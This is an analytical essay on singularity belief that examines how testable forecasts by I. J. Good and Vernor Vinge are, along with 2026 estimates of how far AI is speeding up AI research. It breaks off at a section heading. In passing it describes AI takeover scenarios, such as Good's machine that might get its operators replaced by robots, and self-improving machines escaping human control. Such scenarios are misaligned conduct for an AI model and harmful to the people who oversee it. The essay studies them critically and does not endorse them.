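# Belief in an imminent technological singularity: its commitments, its dates and how far evidence can test them

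## What singularity believers hold, and what would test it

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines more intelligent than humans drive change beyond human prediction or control. Some people expect it soon and fear that it will go badly. In *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L* (2015), the philosopher Luciano Floridi reduced their view to three commitments: that an artificial superintelligence will probably arrive in the foreseeable future, that humanity runs a major risk of being dominated by it, and that people now alive have a primary responsibility to ensure that it either never arrives or arrives in a form that benefits humanity.

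Floridi called these commitments "dogmas" and their holders a church. He also wrote that believers leave both the nature of the event and its date open, though they tend to prefer a date close enough to worry about but too far off for anyone to prove them wrong in their lifetime. His claim about dates is easier to check, because forecasters have predicted dates for the event since the 1960s and some of those dates have passed.

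### The terms

The term "ultraintelligence" comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good, whose 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Most writers today say "superintelligence". An artificial general intelligence (AGI) need only match humans across most intellectual work. Forecasters set different thresholds for AGI, which matters when judging a claim that someone has reached it.

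An intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which intelligent machines design still more intelligent ones. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* divides even this fairly narrow idea into three versions: one that runs on better software alone, one that also needs AI to improve chip technology, and one that needs AI to take over chip production as well. The last would probably start latest and have the longest delays, since it has to wait for new factories.

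"Singularity" is the least precise of these words. The *Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction* quotes the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, who wrote in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983 that humans would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that the world would then pass far beyond human understanding. By 2007 the word had at least three senses, which the writer and researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguished on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). In the first, technology accelerates along smooth curves, so one can calculate roughly when AI will arrive. The second is Vinge's, in which nobody can predict what minds smarter than ours will do. The third is Good's intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky thought that the modest versions of these ideas support one another and that the strong versions conflict. For example, someone who extends today's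 curve of computing power to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines, contradicts both Vinge, who says that no such prediction is possible, and Good, whose machines would break the curve by speeding everything up.

### Who counts as a believer

The word "singularitarian" originally described people who held a particular view about the future. In a glossary posted to a mailing list, *Re: TRANSHUMANIST DEFINITIONS*, Yudkowsky (2001) credited the word to Mark Plus in 1991 and gave its original sense as "one who believes the concept of a Singularity". This is a second-hand report made ten years later, and Yudkowsky had elsewhere worded the old definition a little differently, as someone who "advocates the idea", though both versions require only a view.

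By 1999 "singularitarian" also covered people working towards the singularity. Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST: Singularitarians*, announced a restricted mailing list, whose own description presented its members as people who wanted to bring the singularity about "as fast as possible". Members were to discuss specific efforts, and the list ruled out futuristic debate and discussion of the singularity itself. *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) made the change explicit by defining a singularitarian as someone who believes that creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and works to that end. Believing it possible, or even probable, was no longer enough. An entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, quotes Yudkowsky's later explanation that he had asked Plus for ownership of the word and received it.

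Safety came into the definition gradually. The *Principles*, as revised in 2001, mention "Friendly AI", which the glossary of that year describes as AI whose decisions benefit humans and do not harm them. Yet in the same document Yudkowsky held that humanity's best chance of survival lay in creating the singularity as fast as possible, because otherwise someone would sooner or later build a superweapon first. LessWrong's entry *Singularitarianism*, last edited in 2013, describes the early movement as aiming for a singularity that would benefit all humanity. It also lists looser uses of the word that had developed since. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had titled a chapter of his book "Ich bin ein Singularitarian", meaning his own vision of technology improving the world, and some people applied the word to anyone who predicted a singularity. Yudkowsky suggested, perhaps as a joke, that the original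 activists rename themselves "Elder Singularitarians". According to *The Singularity Wars*, Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute and the Singularity University had almost nothing in common except the word in their names.

Floridi's three commitments are therefore a critic's definition, and it differs from the one the activists chose. The *Principles* exclude anyone who wants to stop the singularity, but such a person may fit Floridi's definition fully. He counts Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk as singularitarians because they issued public warnings, which is very different from working to bring the singularity about. A year later, his *Should we be afraid of AI?* lowered the requirement further, to belief in "true AI" and in Good's explosion, with no mention of a duty to act.

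Many people whom outsiders would call singularitarians reject the label. In *4 Reasons I Don't Identify as a Singularitarian*, Cannon (2016), a transhumanist (someone who favours using technology to extend human capacities), complains that others assume the label fits him because he speaks warmly of exponential trends in computing. When *Singing the Singularity* (Treder, 2009) criticised singularitarians for calling the event desirable, one reader replied that nobody in the circle around the Singularity Institute assumed it would be good, and that Treder had relied on a ten-year-old declaration that Yudkowsky himself no longer accepted. Some people do accept the label. Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance*, for example, is by someone who prints it on his business card. "Singularity believer" is a less loaded term for anyone who holds the three commitments, whether they hope for a good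 singularity or want none at all.

### Three commitments that come apart

A person can accept any one of the commitments without the others, and some people have. Yudkowsky recalls in the *Principles* that he was once sure a superintelligent mind would also be super-ethical. Someone who believes that can expect such a machine soon without seeing it as a threat. Good went further and opened his paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, which would make delay dangerous.

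A person can also accept only the first two. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, Vinge (1993) asked whether anyone can avoid such progress and, if not, whether anyone can guide events so that humans survive. A reader who answers no to both believes in the machine and the threat, but has no reason to think that this generation can do anything about either. Yudkowsky discussed a stranger combination, which he named the "Shiva-Singularity", that fully accepts the threat but reverses the duty to prevent it. He wrote that even if we somehow knew that any superintelligence would exterminate humanity, creating it might still be a goal worth sharing, because dying in the creation of something better struck him as less pointless than dying of old age or in a war.

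Floridi agrees that humanity would be in deep trouble if a superintelligence appeared, but he rejects the idea that one will. Treder still counted himself among the critics, although he expected some discontinuity driven by intelligence, probably before 2100, and wanted people to steer it towards a good outcome.

Separating the three commitments matters for testing because the passage of time directly tests only one of them. If a predicted date passes and no superintelligence has appeared, that counts against the claim that it was near, but not against the claim that it would be dangerous. Evidence from weaker machines may change one's confidence about the danger, but a direct test would require a superintelligence, and by the believers' own account nobody should want to run that test. The third commitment is partly a moral claim. Observation can undermine this commitment by showing that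 the event is remote, harmless or beyond anyone's control, but cannot test it directly.

Someone who campaigned to prevent the singularity can read an uneventful decade as a success, whereas someone who only waited for it would have to count that decade against their forecast. Campaigners should therefore say beforehand what they expect to happen if the campaign fails, because otherwise no outcome could count against their forecast.

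### What makes a dated claim testable

Evidence can test a claim about when an event will happen only if the forecaster meets three conditions. The forecaster must define the event clearly enough that people with opposing views could agree on whether it has happened, give a calendar date or a probability attached to one, and say in advance which result would count against the claim.

Floridi's favourite example is the 1995 prediction by Robert Metcalfe, a co-inventor of the Ethernet networking standard, that the internet would collapse catastrophically in 1996. Metcalfe promised to eat his words if it did not, and in 1997 he put the article through a food processor in public and drank it. Floridi wished that singularitarians were as bold, and offered a similar wager. He would eat a plate of aubergine, which he hates, if a program won the gold medal of the Loebner Prize before 16 July 2018.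 The prize is a contest based on Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for human in conversation. Floridi's wager was testable but narrow, because a program could have fooled the judges without showing that superintelligence was on its way.

A target differs from a forecast, although both come with dates. *The Plan to Singularity*, a strategy document written before the Singularity Institute was founded in July 2000, gave 2010 as its target date and added that 2005 would be better. Missing a target shows that a plan failed or never started, but it refutes a prediction only if someone also said they expected to hit the target.

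Dates can escape testing in at least four ways. The examples are invented.

- The date rolls forward. A researcher says "within thirty years" in 1980, says it again in 1995, and is still saying it in 2010.
- Nobody has defined the event. "By 2040, AI will have changed what it means to be human."
- The date lies beyond the speaker's life. A professor of seventy announces that superintelligence will arrive in 2110.
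- The forecaster revises without admitting error. One book gives 2025, the next gives 2035, and the second never mentions the first.

An undefined event is probably the worst of these faults, because waiting can't settle the claim, and the three senses of "singularity" make it easy to switch to another event when the first doesn't happen. A date beyond the speaker's life is a milder fault, since someone else can check the professor's claim in 2110. Rolling dates and silent revisions are faults of record-keeping more than of belief. Forecasters should change their dates when they learn something, and one who moves from 2025 to 2035 and explains why has done nothing wrong. But readers who see only the latest date can't tell whether the earlier forecasts were right.

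### Forecasts that come as probabilities

Careful forecasters usually give probabilities, and no single outcome can refute a probability strictly between 0 and 100%. Suppose someone puts a 30% chance on AGI by 2030. If 2030 ends without AGI, the forecaster can fairly say that they considered this more likely. If AGI does arrive by then, they can fairly say that events with a 30% chance often happen.

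A single outcome is still evidence, and its strength can be calculated. This forecaster gave AGI a 30% chance; suppose a sceptic gave it 5%. If AGI arrives, the forecaster will have given the actual outcome six times the probability that the sceptic did, which is substantial evidence in the forecaster's favour. If it has not arrived by 2030, the evidence favours the sceptic, but only by 95 to 70, or about 1.4 to 1, so it should barely change the view of anyone who was undecided between the two. If the forecaster had said 95%, the same outcome would favour the sceptic by 19 to 1.

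Probabilities can be tested over many forecasts. If someone makes a hundred separate forecasts of 30%, about thirty of the events should happen, and if the events are independent, the count will usually fall between roughly 21 and 39. If sixty happen, the forecaster's probabilities were too low. A common measure is the Brier score, which squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not) and averages over all the forecasts, so lower is better. A forecast of 30% scores 0.49 when the event happens and 0.09 when it does not. If such events happen 30% of the time, this forecaster will average 0.21, while someone who says 90% about the same events will average 0.57. Someone who answers 50% to everything will average 0.25.

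The singularity, however, will happen at most once, so nobody can build a track record of predicting it. One can instead score a forecaster on many smaller predictions, such as what AI systems will be able to do next year, though skill at those may not carry over to predicting the singularity. Or one can collect many people's predictions of the singularity, but these all depend on the same outcome and will tend to be wrong together. A forecaster can also spread the probability over the years, say 10% by 2030, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2060, so that each decade without a singularity counts against the forecast by an amount known beforehand.

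The same four questions apply to I. J. Good in 1965 and to the AI companies in 2026, whether the forecaster gives a year or a percentage: what they predicted, by when, what would have counted against the prediction, and what happened.

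## I. J. Good's forecast of 1965: an ultraintelligent machine by 2000

I. J. Good was a statistician who worked with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, where he helped to run some of the first electronic computers. The two men discussed intelligent machines during the war. Good wrote his 1965 paper after studying artificial neural networks, and most of it discusses how a brain or such a network might store and recall meanings. The argument for an intelligence explosion takes up one paragraph near the start. The forecast comes at the end, among conclusions that Good described as mainly his own opinions.

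### The argument

In steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. By definition, an ultraintelligent machine far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
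5. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus the last invention that humans need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The definition implies fairly directly that the machine could design better machines, though this assumes that surpassing any single person is enough, when a large team would presumably have built the first one. The definition does not imply an explosion, because it doesn't specify how much better each new machine would be or how long it would take to develop.

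In a 1962 chapter, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good defined "explosive" as far faster than had ever occurred before in any science. That is a demanding standard, but it doesn't require unlimited progress.

Good also answered two objections in the 1965 paper. The computer scientist B. V. Bowden had said on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a human, since it was easier to make humans in the usual way. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but thought it fairly probable that an ultraintelligent machine could be built for twice the cost. He gave no calculation for this. The other objection came from a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its successor for fear of losing its job. Good replied that the machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment.

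The proviso about docility is awkward because humans are to learn from the machine how to control it, yet it must already be docile when they ask. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012) quotes a 1959 report in which Good had already written that the explosion might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. By 1970 he had also dismissed relying on switching off the power, because the machine might recommend its own operators, recommend that they be well paid, and later replace them with robots.

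### What the machine would be worth

Good said little to defend his opening claim that human survival depends on building the machine early. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, the documentary film-maker James Barrat attributes the claim to Good's worries about the nuclear arms race, pollution and war, which Good thought only better thinking could solve.

To estimate the machine's value, Good started from an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world. He suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, or a "megakeynes". He added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning the value could be negative, since the human race might become redundant. He doubted that anyone would raise more than about £100 million, a thousandth of Keynes's estimated worth, to build it.

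The uncertain sign matters more than Good's light tone suggests. A one-in-a-billion chance of success is worth £100 million if success is sure to bring a megakeynes. If success is as likely to cost a megakeynes as to bring one, its expected value is zero and the £100 million is wasted, however likely success is. The case for building early therefore depends on how likely the machine is to be docile, and Good gave no figure for that probability.

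### The dates

Good made at least four forecasts in eleven years. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Muehlhauser (2016) collected them from the original documents.

| Written | What Good expected | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | "A really useful artificial brain", then an explosion | About 1979, with a range of roughly 1972 to 1989, if it happened within a century |
| 1962 | Machines that design better machines, then an explosion in science | 1978 |
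| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, then an explosion | "More probable than not" within the twentieth century |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994, give or take ten years |

The abstract of *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970) gives only "within a few decades"; the more precise date comes from a page of the paper that Muehlhauser cites. Good's expected date moved 16 years later between 1962 and 1970, a mild case of a forecast being postponed as time passes. The 1965 forecast doesn't conflict with the earlier ones, because someone who expects a machine in 1978 will also think it probable by 2000.

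These forecasts were quite testable by the standards of the field. Good's definition is strict enough that believers and sceptics could agree that no such machine existed in 2000, and he attached either a year or a probability to its arrival. He also came close to describing failure in advance when he allowed, in his 1962 chapter, that machine intelligence might have a ceiling. If so, machines would be very useful for retrieving information, and would translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, but most of their work would look uninspired by the standards of gifted humans. Any explosion would then have to come from specially bred human geniuses. Good thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling existed.

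### The arithmetic of an explosion

Simple arithmetic shows what Good assumed when he wrote "unquestionably". Suppose each machine designs a successor twice as capable as itself, and the first generation takes two years. The table gives the total years elapsed, depending on how long the later generations take.

| Generations completed | Each takes half as long as the last | Each takes equally long | Each takes twice as long as the last |
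|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 6 | 14 |
| 4 | 3.75 | 8 | 30 |
| 10 | 3.996 | 20 | 2,046 |

If the first generation takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, all of them fit into four years, however many there are. If every generation takes two years, capability keeps doubling at that fast but steady rate. If each takes twice as long as the one before, progress soon becomes too slow to notice. Machines design better machines in all three cases, as Good said they would, but only the first case produces an explosion.

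That case can't continue indefinitely in the real world. The tenth generation would take about 34 hours and the twentieth about two minutes, and at some point the machines would have to wait for an experiment or a delivery of chips. By then they might far surpass human abilities, which is all Good's definition requires.

If the first generation takes two years and each later one takes a fixed fraction *r* of the time of the one before, the total is 2/(1 − *r*) years. That is four years if the time halves with each generation (*r* = 0.5), 20 years if *r* is 0.9, and 200 years if *r* is 0.99. Even a slight, constant speed-up therefore leads to an explosion in theory, but perhaps not one that people now alive would see.

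Even if each generation is quicker than the last, though, the total time may not be finite. Suppose each generation takes two years divided by its number, so the first takes two years, the second one year and the third two-thirds of a year. The total then grows without limit. Ten generations take just under six years, a hundred take a little over ten, and a thousand take about fifteen.

The size of each improvement also matters. Suppose each generation again takes half as long as the last, but the first improves capability by only 10%, the next by 5%, the next by 2.5% and so on. After four years the machines would have gone through an endless series of redesigns and be about 21% more capable than when they started.

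### Thorstad's objections and the replies

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that nobody has given good reason to expect an intelligence explosion. According to Riley Harris's summary of the paper, Thorstad holds that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence and that several considerations count against it, though he does not claim to prove an explosion impossible.

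One is diminishing returns. Researchers tend to make the easiest discoveries first, so later ones take more work. The capacity of computer chips doubled roughly every two years from 1971 to 2014, but only because the industry spent far more money and labour on it. By one leading estimate, the productivity of that research fell by a factor of 18. An AI system might work faster than human engineers and still face the same problem.

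Another is bottlenecks. AI progress relies on many components, and any essential one that is hard to speed up holds back the whole. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) consider two necessary processes with equal computing costs that add up to the total. If AI makes one of them a thousand times cheaper, the total cost falls only by about half. Thorstad adds that money, energy and physics also set limits, and that exponential improvements in hardware have brought only linear gains on problems such as chess and weather prediction.

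Thorstad then turns to the arguments in favour. The philosopher David Chalmers proposed that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His example was Turing, whose modest advantage in design ability over the average person made an enormous difference to what he could design. Thorstad answers that this shows at most that the principle held at one point, whereas an explosion needs it to hold at every point along the way. Likewise, the total in the table stays below four years only if every later generation keeps to the pattern. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that roughly constant design effort had doubled the capacity of computer systems every 18 months, so more intelligent designers would speed this up. But design effort had in fact been rising steeply.

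The best reply to the point about diminishing returns starts from that same fact. One reader of Harris's summary cited work by Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) on models of economic growth in which ideas do get harder to find. If AI can do most useful tasks, and the income it earns can buy more AI workers, then research effort grows with its results, and growth can still accelerate. Chip research needed ever more people, whose supply grows slowly, but the supply of AI researchers might grow faster. A defender of the paper answered that it never treated diminishing returns as decisive, and that these models describe the economy rather than machine intelligence. The second point seems weak, because innovation drives growth in the models. Another reader made the better point that even a tenfold acceleration of the economy would not show that machines could overpower people.

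A different reply to the objection about bottlenecks was that a shortage in one place need not stop everything. If data runs short, researchers can look for algorithms that need less of it or use computing power to produce more. One commenter also thought the same objection would have ruled out superhuman machines in chess and Go, yet those had been built. The comparison is limited because a change to a chess program can be tested within minutes, while a new idea for training a large AI system may take weeks of scarce computing time to test.

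The same commenter suggested that humans must be close to the least intelligent beings that could design something more intelligent than themselves, which would mean that intelligence could far exceed ours. The commenter also asked what evidence, short of an intelligence explosion itself, could convince Thorstad. A critic ought to be able to answer that, just as a believer ought to say what would refute the forecast.

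### What measurements showed in 2026

One possible test of Good's claim is to measure how strongly AI already speeds up AI research. Cunningham and colleagues quote Good's statement that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and reply that it may not if ideas become harder to find or some input runs short. Their model centres on algorithmic efficiency, or how little computing power it takes to train an AI system of a given ability. They ask by what percentage the amount of new improvement per year rises when existing efficiency is 1% higher, a number economists call an elasticity. Without more human staff or hardware, growth accelerates if the elasticity is above 1, stays steady if it is exactly 1, and slows towards zero if it is below 1.

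When the elasticity is *E*, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1 − *E*) times as long as the one before. Each doubling therefore takes half as long as the last if the elasticity is 2, the same time if it is 1, and twice as long if it is 0, which matches the earlier table.

Two effects contribute to the elasticity. Past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find, and in industries from farming to semiconductors this effect alone has produced a figure well below 1. In AI research there is a second effect, because better algorithms produce more capable AI systems, which then help to find still better algorithms. The question is whether the second effect makes up for the shortfall. Cunningham and colleagues answer it by multiplying three quantities, whose product must exceed 1:

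- the return to research, which they put at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year;
- the response of AI capability to better algorithms, which they put at about 6.5 on a scale derived from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite measure of AI performance;
- the increase in research productivity for each extra point on that index, which is the least certain of the three.

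Each point of capability would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for the acceleration to sustain itself, since 1 divided by 6.5 is about 0.15. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from engineers' reports of their own speed that the actual figure has been around 9% since coding agents appeared. Multiplying that by 6.5 gives about 0.6, below the required 1. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough but seems to be getting stronger.

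The margin depends on uncertain assumptions. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but the estimates they list run from 1.5-fold to tenfold. With the highest figure and everything else unchanged, the return to research rises to about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, which the 9% would already exceed. The lowest estimates would raise the threshold. So would research effort growing much faster than threefold, because each unit of effort would then have achieved less. Some evidence suggests this may have happened, as OpenAI has reported that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI rose a hundredfold in six months. In METR (2026), a research note from an organisation that measures AI capabilities, two of these researchers called the calibration "very loose". They did not find the evidence for any particular bottleneck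 overwhelming, and said they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

The figure for research productivity depends heavily on what AI companies and their staff report. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a progression from chatbots that produced short snippets, which people copied into their own files, to agents that write and edit whole files. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Anthropic's model Claude now writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before the preview release of its coding tool, and code output per person has risen eightfold. These changes are large, but the company is reporting on its own product, and lines of code are a poor measure of discovery. Technical workers surveyed about how much AI speeds up their work have given figures between 1.4 and 2 times, while Anthropic put the gain at roughly 4 times in its documentation for Claude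 Mythos Preview. Cunningham and colleagues find the size of these gains hard to interpret but think the upward trend is clear.

Tests that don't rely on self-reports have had less dramatic results. METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. As The Decoder reports, 82 improvements had made the training 33 times faster, and METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work for each further 1%. METR then gave six AI models the record-holding version of March 2026 and up to $10,000 to spend. So far they have made only small contributions. The test is hard because people had already found the easy improvements, but in an intelligence explosion AI would have to succeed at tasks this hard many times over.

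In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent that helps to optimise an algorithm with a robot that helps to pick apples. Several prominent researchers grant that such agents contribute to frontier research but say they pick only the low-hanging fruit. If so, a burst of rapid progress may end once the easy improvements have been made. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts" because AI will probably help with some parts of training much more than others.

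They also suggest that AI systems might become extremely good at improving algorithms, where changes are easy to check, without becoming much better at other things. Good's definition obscures this possibility, because the resulting acceleration could begin long before any machine surpassed humans in every intellectual activity, and it might never produce one that did.

### The missed date and Good's change of mind

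The twentieth century ended without an ultraintelligent machine. How much that counts against Good depends on what he meant by "more probable than not". If he meant 60%, and a sceptic at the time would have said 5%, the outcome favours the sceptic by 95 to 40, or about 2.4 to 1, which is fairly weak evidence against Good. His 1970 forecast does worse. If he meant "give or take ten years" as the standard deviation of a bell curve centred on 1994, the forecast implied a chance of less than one in a thousand that the machine would still not exist in 2026.

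Good was much better at predicting how people would try to build the machine. He expected it to use a very large artificial neural network with many parts working in parallel, to learn partly by reinforcement, and to be very good with language. He also thought the network might learn meanings from experience, so that its designers would not need a detailed theory of them. This is a fair description of today's leading systems, except for his suggestion that the artificial neurons might communicate by tiny radio transmitters. Good understood the technology well but still misjudged its arrival by decades.

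Good later changed his mind about the outcome, though apparently not about the mechanism. In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biography. He wrote one, and Barrat later obtained a copy from Good's longtime assistant. In it Good recalled the opening sentence of the 1965 paper, attributed it to the Cold War, and said he now suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought that "we are lemmings" and that international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over.

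The reason he gave contradicts his earlier view. In his chapter of 1962, Good imagined that America and Russia would build the first two machines, which would meet at a summit conference and presumably decide to join together. He called this a possible route to world government. By 1998 he still expected the machines to take over, but he no longer thought rivalry between countries would end this way. He had once urged people to build the machine early, but now he thought they could not stop it. In the terms of Floridi's three commitments, he had come to accept the threat in full and had given up on the duty.

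Good's date was wrong. But nobody has built an ultraintelligent machine, so his conditional claim that one would set off an intelligence explosion is untested, as is his guess that ultraintelligence would cost only about twice as much as ordinary human intelligence. The missed date neither supports nor refutes the conditional claim, and anyone can attach a new date to it. The arithmetic is a stronger objection, because it shows that machines could keep designing better machines forever without an explosion. Whether they would cause one depends on quantities that researchers have only begun to estimate. If the feedback stays too weak to sustain itself even as machines take over more of the research, that will count against Good's claim.

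## Vernor Vinge's forecast of 1993: between 2005 and 2030

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay prepared for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that humans would create an intelligence greater than their own within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He thought Good had captured the essence of the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequence, which was that such a machine would no more be our tool than we are the tools of rabbits.

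Floridi charges that believers leave both the event and its date open. This is about half true of Vinge, who gave calendar dates and kept to them but described the event so broadly that people could disagree about whether it had happened.

### The dates

The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to Vinge that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like his for thirty years. The deadline "within thirty years" depends on when it is stated. It meant by 1993 to someone who heard it in 1963, and by 2023 to Vinge's audience. To avoid this ambiguity, Vinge responded that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

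The precaution proved useful when *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013) reprinted the essay in an anthology, where "during the next 30 years" could suggest 2043 to anyone who didn't know when he had written it. The calendar dates follow almost immediately, with a note from 2003 in which he still called the range of 2005 to 2030 reasonable.

Vinge also needed a reason to think his forecast was better if thirty years of similar ones had failed, and he relied mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants agreed with the roboticist Hans Moravec that computers were ten to forty years from matching the raw power of the human brain. That range, 2002 to 2032, is close to Vinge's window. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain, and another thought the gap might be a factor of ten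 billion. If computing power doubles every 18 months, the smaller gap takes about 15 years to close and the larger one about 50, until about 2042.

Vinge kept to his original dates, although Good had moved his own expected date later. He stood by both ends of the window in Reason's *Superhuman Imagination*, an interview from about 2007, and later told a conference on applied AI that the schedule still held (Vinge, 2010). He was 48 when he wrote the essay and would have been 86 at the end of 2030, so he had some chance of living to see his forecast fail. He died in March 2024, aged 79, according to Locus' *Vernor Vinge (1944-2024)* (2024).

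Vinge later added conditions. McCauley (2009), in *Vernor Vinge Norwescon 33 Interview*, asked him at roughly the halfway point whether his forecast was on track. Vinge thought so, but he amended it to exclude catastrophes such as nuclear war. This seems fair, because everyone would notice a nuclear war, so nobody could falsely blame one if the singularity had not happened by 2030. He added a more awkward condition in Roland Berger's *Should we fear AI and singularity?* (2018), where he said he would be surprised if the singularity had not happened by 2030 "if such a development is possible". If it has not happened by then, a defender of the forecast could say that it was never possible. It is hard to see how anyone could check that claim, though the defender would have to stop believing in the singularity to make it.

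Vinge's window stays open until the end of 2030, but some accounts have already marked the forecast as failed. Boys Who Cried AI's *Vernor Vinge*, an entry in an online archive of AI predictions, lists it as "Closed" with a predicted arrival of 2023 and omits the window. *Deep Dive The Coming Technological Singularity* (2023) also gives Vinge's predicted date as around 2023. The abstract of Vinge's essay does say "within thirty years", but he expressly offered the window as the more specific version. The abstract also predicts only "the technological means" by 2023, and people could have the means for some time before anyone managed to use them.

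### Four routes to one event

Vinge thought superhuman intelligence could arrive in any of four ways:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhuman entity;
- links between people and computers so close that the users "may reasonably be considered superhumanly intelligent";
- biological improvements to the human intellect.

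Any one of the four routes would be enough, which makes the forecast more likely to come true. Suppose each had a 30% chance of succeeding by 2030. If the four were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 76%. If they all succeeded or failed together, it would still be 30%. The chance would probably be somewhere between these figures, because Vinge wrote that the first three routes depend largely on better hardware, and his 2003 notes add that the fourth does too, indirectly. In 2010 he called the breadth of the research one of the strongest arguments for expecting a singularity.

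Counting human-computer teams as superhuman makes the event harder to recognise. Vinge wrote in 1993 that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably "max any written intelligence test in existence". If that is enough for a team to count as superhuman, the event had already happened, twelve years before the window opened. He obviously meant more than that, but he didn't say how much more.

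Vinge conceded part of the problem in his contribution to *The Singularity* (2008), a special report by Zorpette, Horgan and colleagues in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. He wrote that if humanity and its networks became a superhuman being, there might be no explicit evidence of it, and people could still argue about whether the singularity had occurred. By then he had also added a fifth route, "Digital Gaia", in which the world's embedded microprocessors jointly become superhuman.

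Another contributor, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, was more specific about machines. He wanted any true AGI to have the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language of a four-year-old, the manual dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old. Researchers can test a machine for each of these abilities. Brooks also strongly suspected that AI with recognisably human cognition and consciousness would not arrive before 2030, so his sceptical forecast can be checked at about the same time as Vinge's.

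Vinge (2007), *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, uses a stricter definition, in which the singularity requires creatures who surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension". This is much closer to Good's ultraintelligent machine, and it rules out the PhD with the workstation. The singularity in this sense had not happened by October 2026, though someone could argue that people working with today's networks and AI systems already qualify under the looser 1993 definition.

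### The signs he expected

Vinge also described signs that the singularity was approaching. Automation would replace increasingly high-level jobs until only a small and shrinking elite did truly productive work, and the old predictions of technological unemployment would finally come true. Ideas would spread faster, and even the most radical would soon become commonplace. He recalled that new ideas took decades to enter the culture when he began writing, but by 1993 this seemed to take about eighteen months, though he admitted that he might just be losing his imagination with age.

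Neither sign is a precise test. Vinge gave no level of unemployment and no year for it. Software was already taking over routine drafting and algebra in 1993, and people who rejected the singularity would also have expected more of this, so seeing more of it is barely evidence for either side. Mass unemployment among professionals would be better evidence. The internet would have made ideas spread faster whether or not anything superhuman was coming.

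His sign of failure was much better, because it named a measurable quantity, a direction and a rough date. He said that if the brain turned out to be far more powerful than most people at the workshop believed, or if machines could not think at all, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because nobody would be able to automate the design work needed to improve it further. Performance did not level off, and in 2010 Vinge reported that hardware still seemed to be following Moravec's curve. The forecast deserves only modest credit for this, because the rising cost of chip research, which Thorstad stresses, could have hidden the failure to automate design that Vinge had in mind.

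By 2003 he thought he had missed the strongest objection, that people might build the hardware but never learn to write the software. He half-jokingly proposed a law that the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. If a computer ten times as powerful adds one unit of usefulness, one a million times as powerful adds only six. In his 2007 talk he described a failure of this kind, which would leave elderly nerds in care homes asking in 2040 where the singularity was. Large software projects would collapse more and more spectacularly, demand for better chips would fall because nobody could use them, and manufacturers would slow down even though physics still allowed improvement.

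These later signs have no dates, but they form a recognisable sequence. One was that writing software would remain a job for software engineers. Anthropic's claim that its model now writes most of the company's code counts against this, though engineers still direct the work.

Sceptics used Vinge's signs too. A contributor to Edge (2013), an online forum for scientists and writers, wrote that "all the symptoms are absent". Vinge had predicted that without a singularity there would be a glut of technical riches that nobody properly absorbed, and the contributor thought this was happening. The same piece claimed that there was no business model for a singularity and that nobody who mattered saw any reason to create one. That claim was testable, and it has held up badly, since several large companies now say they are trying to build superintelligence.

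### How the passing years count

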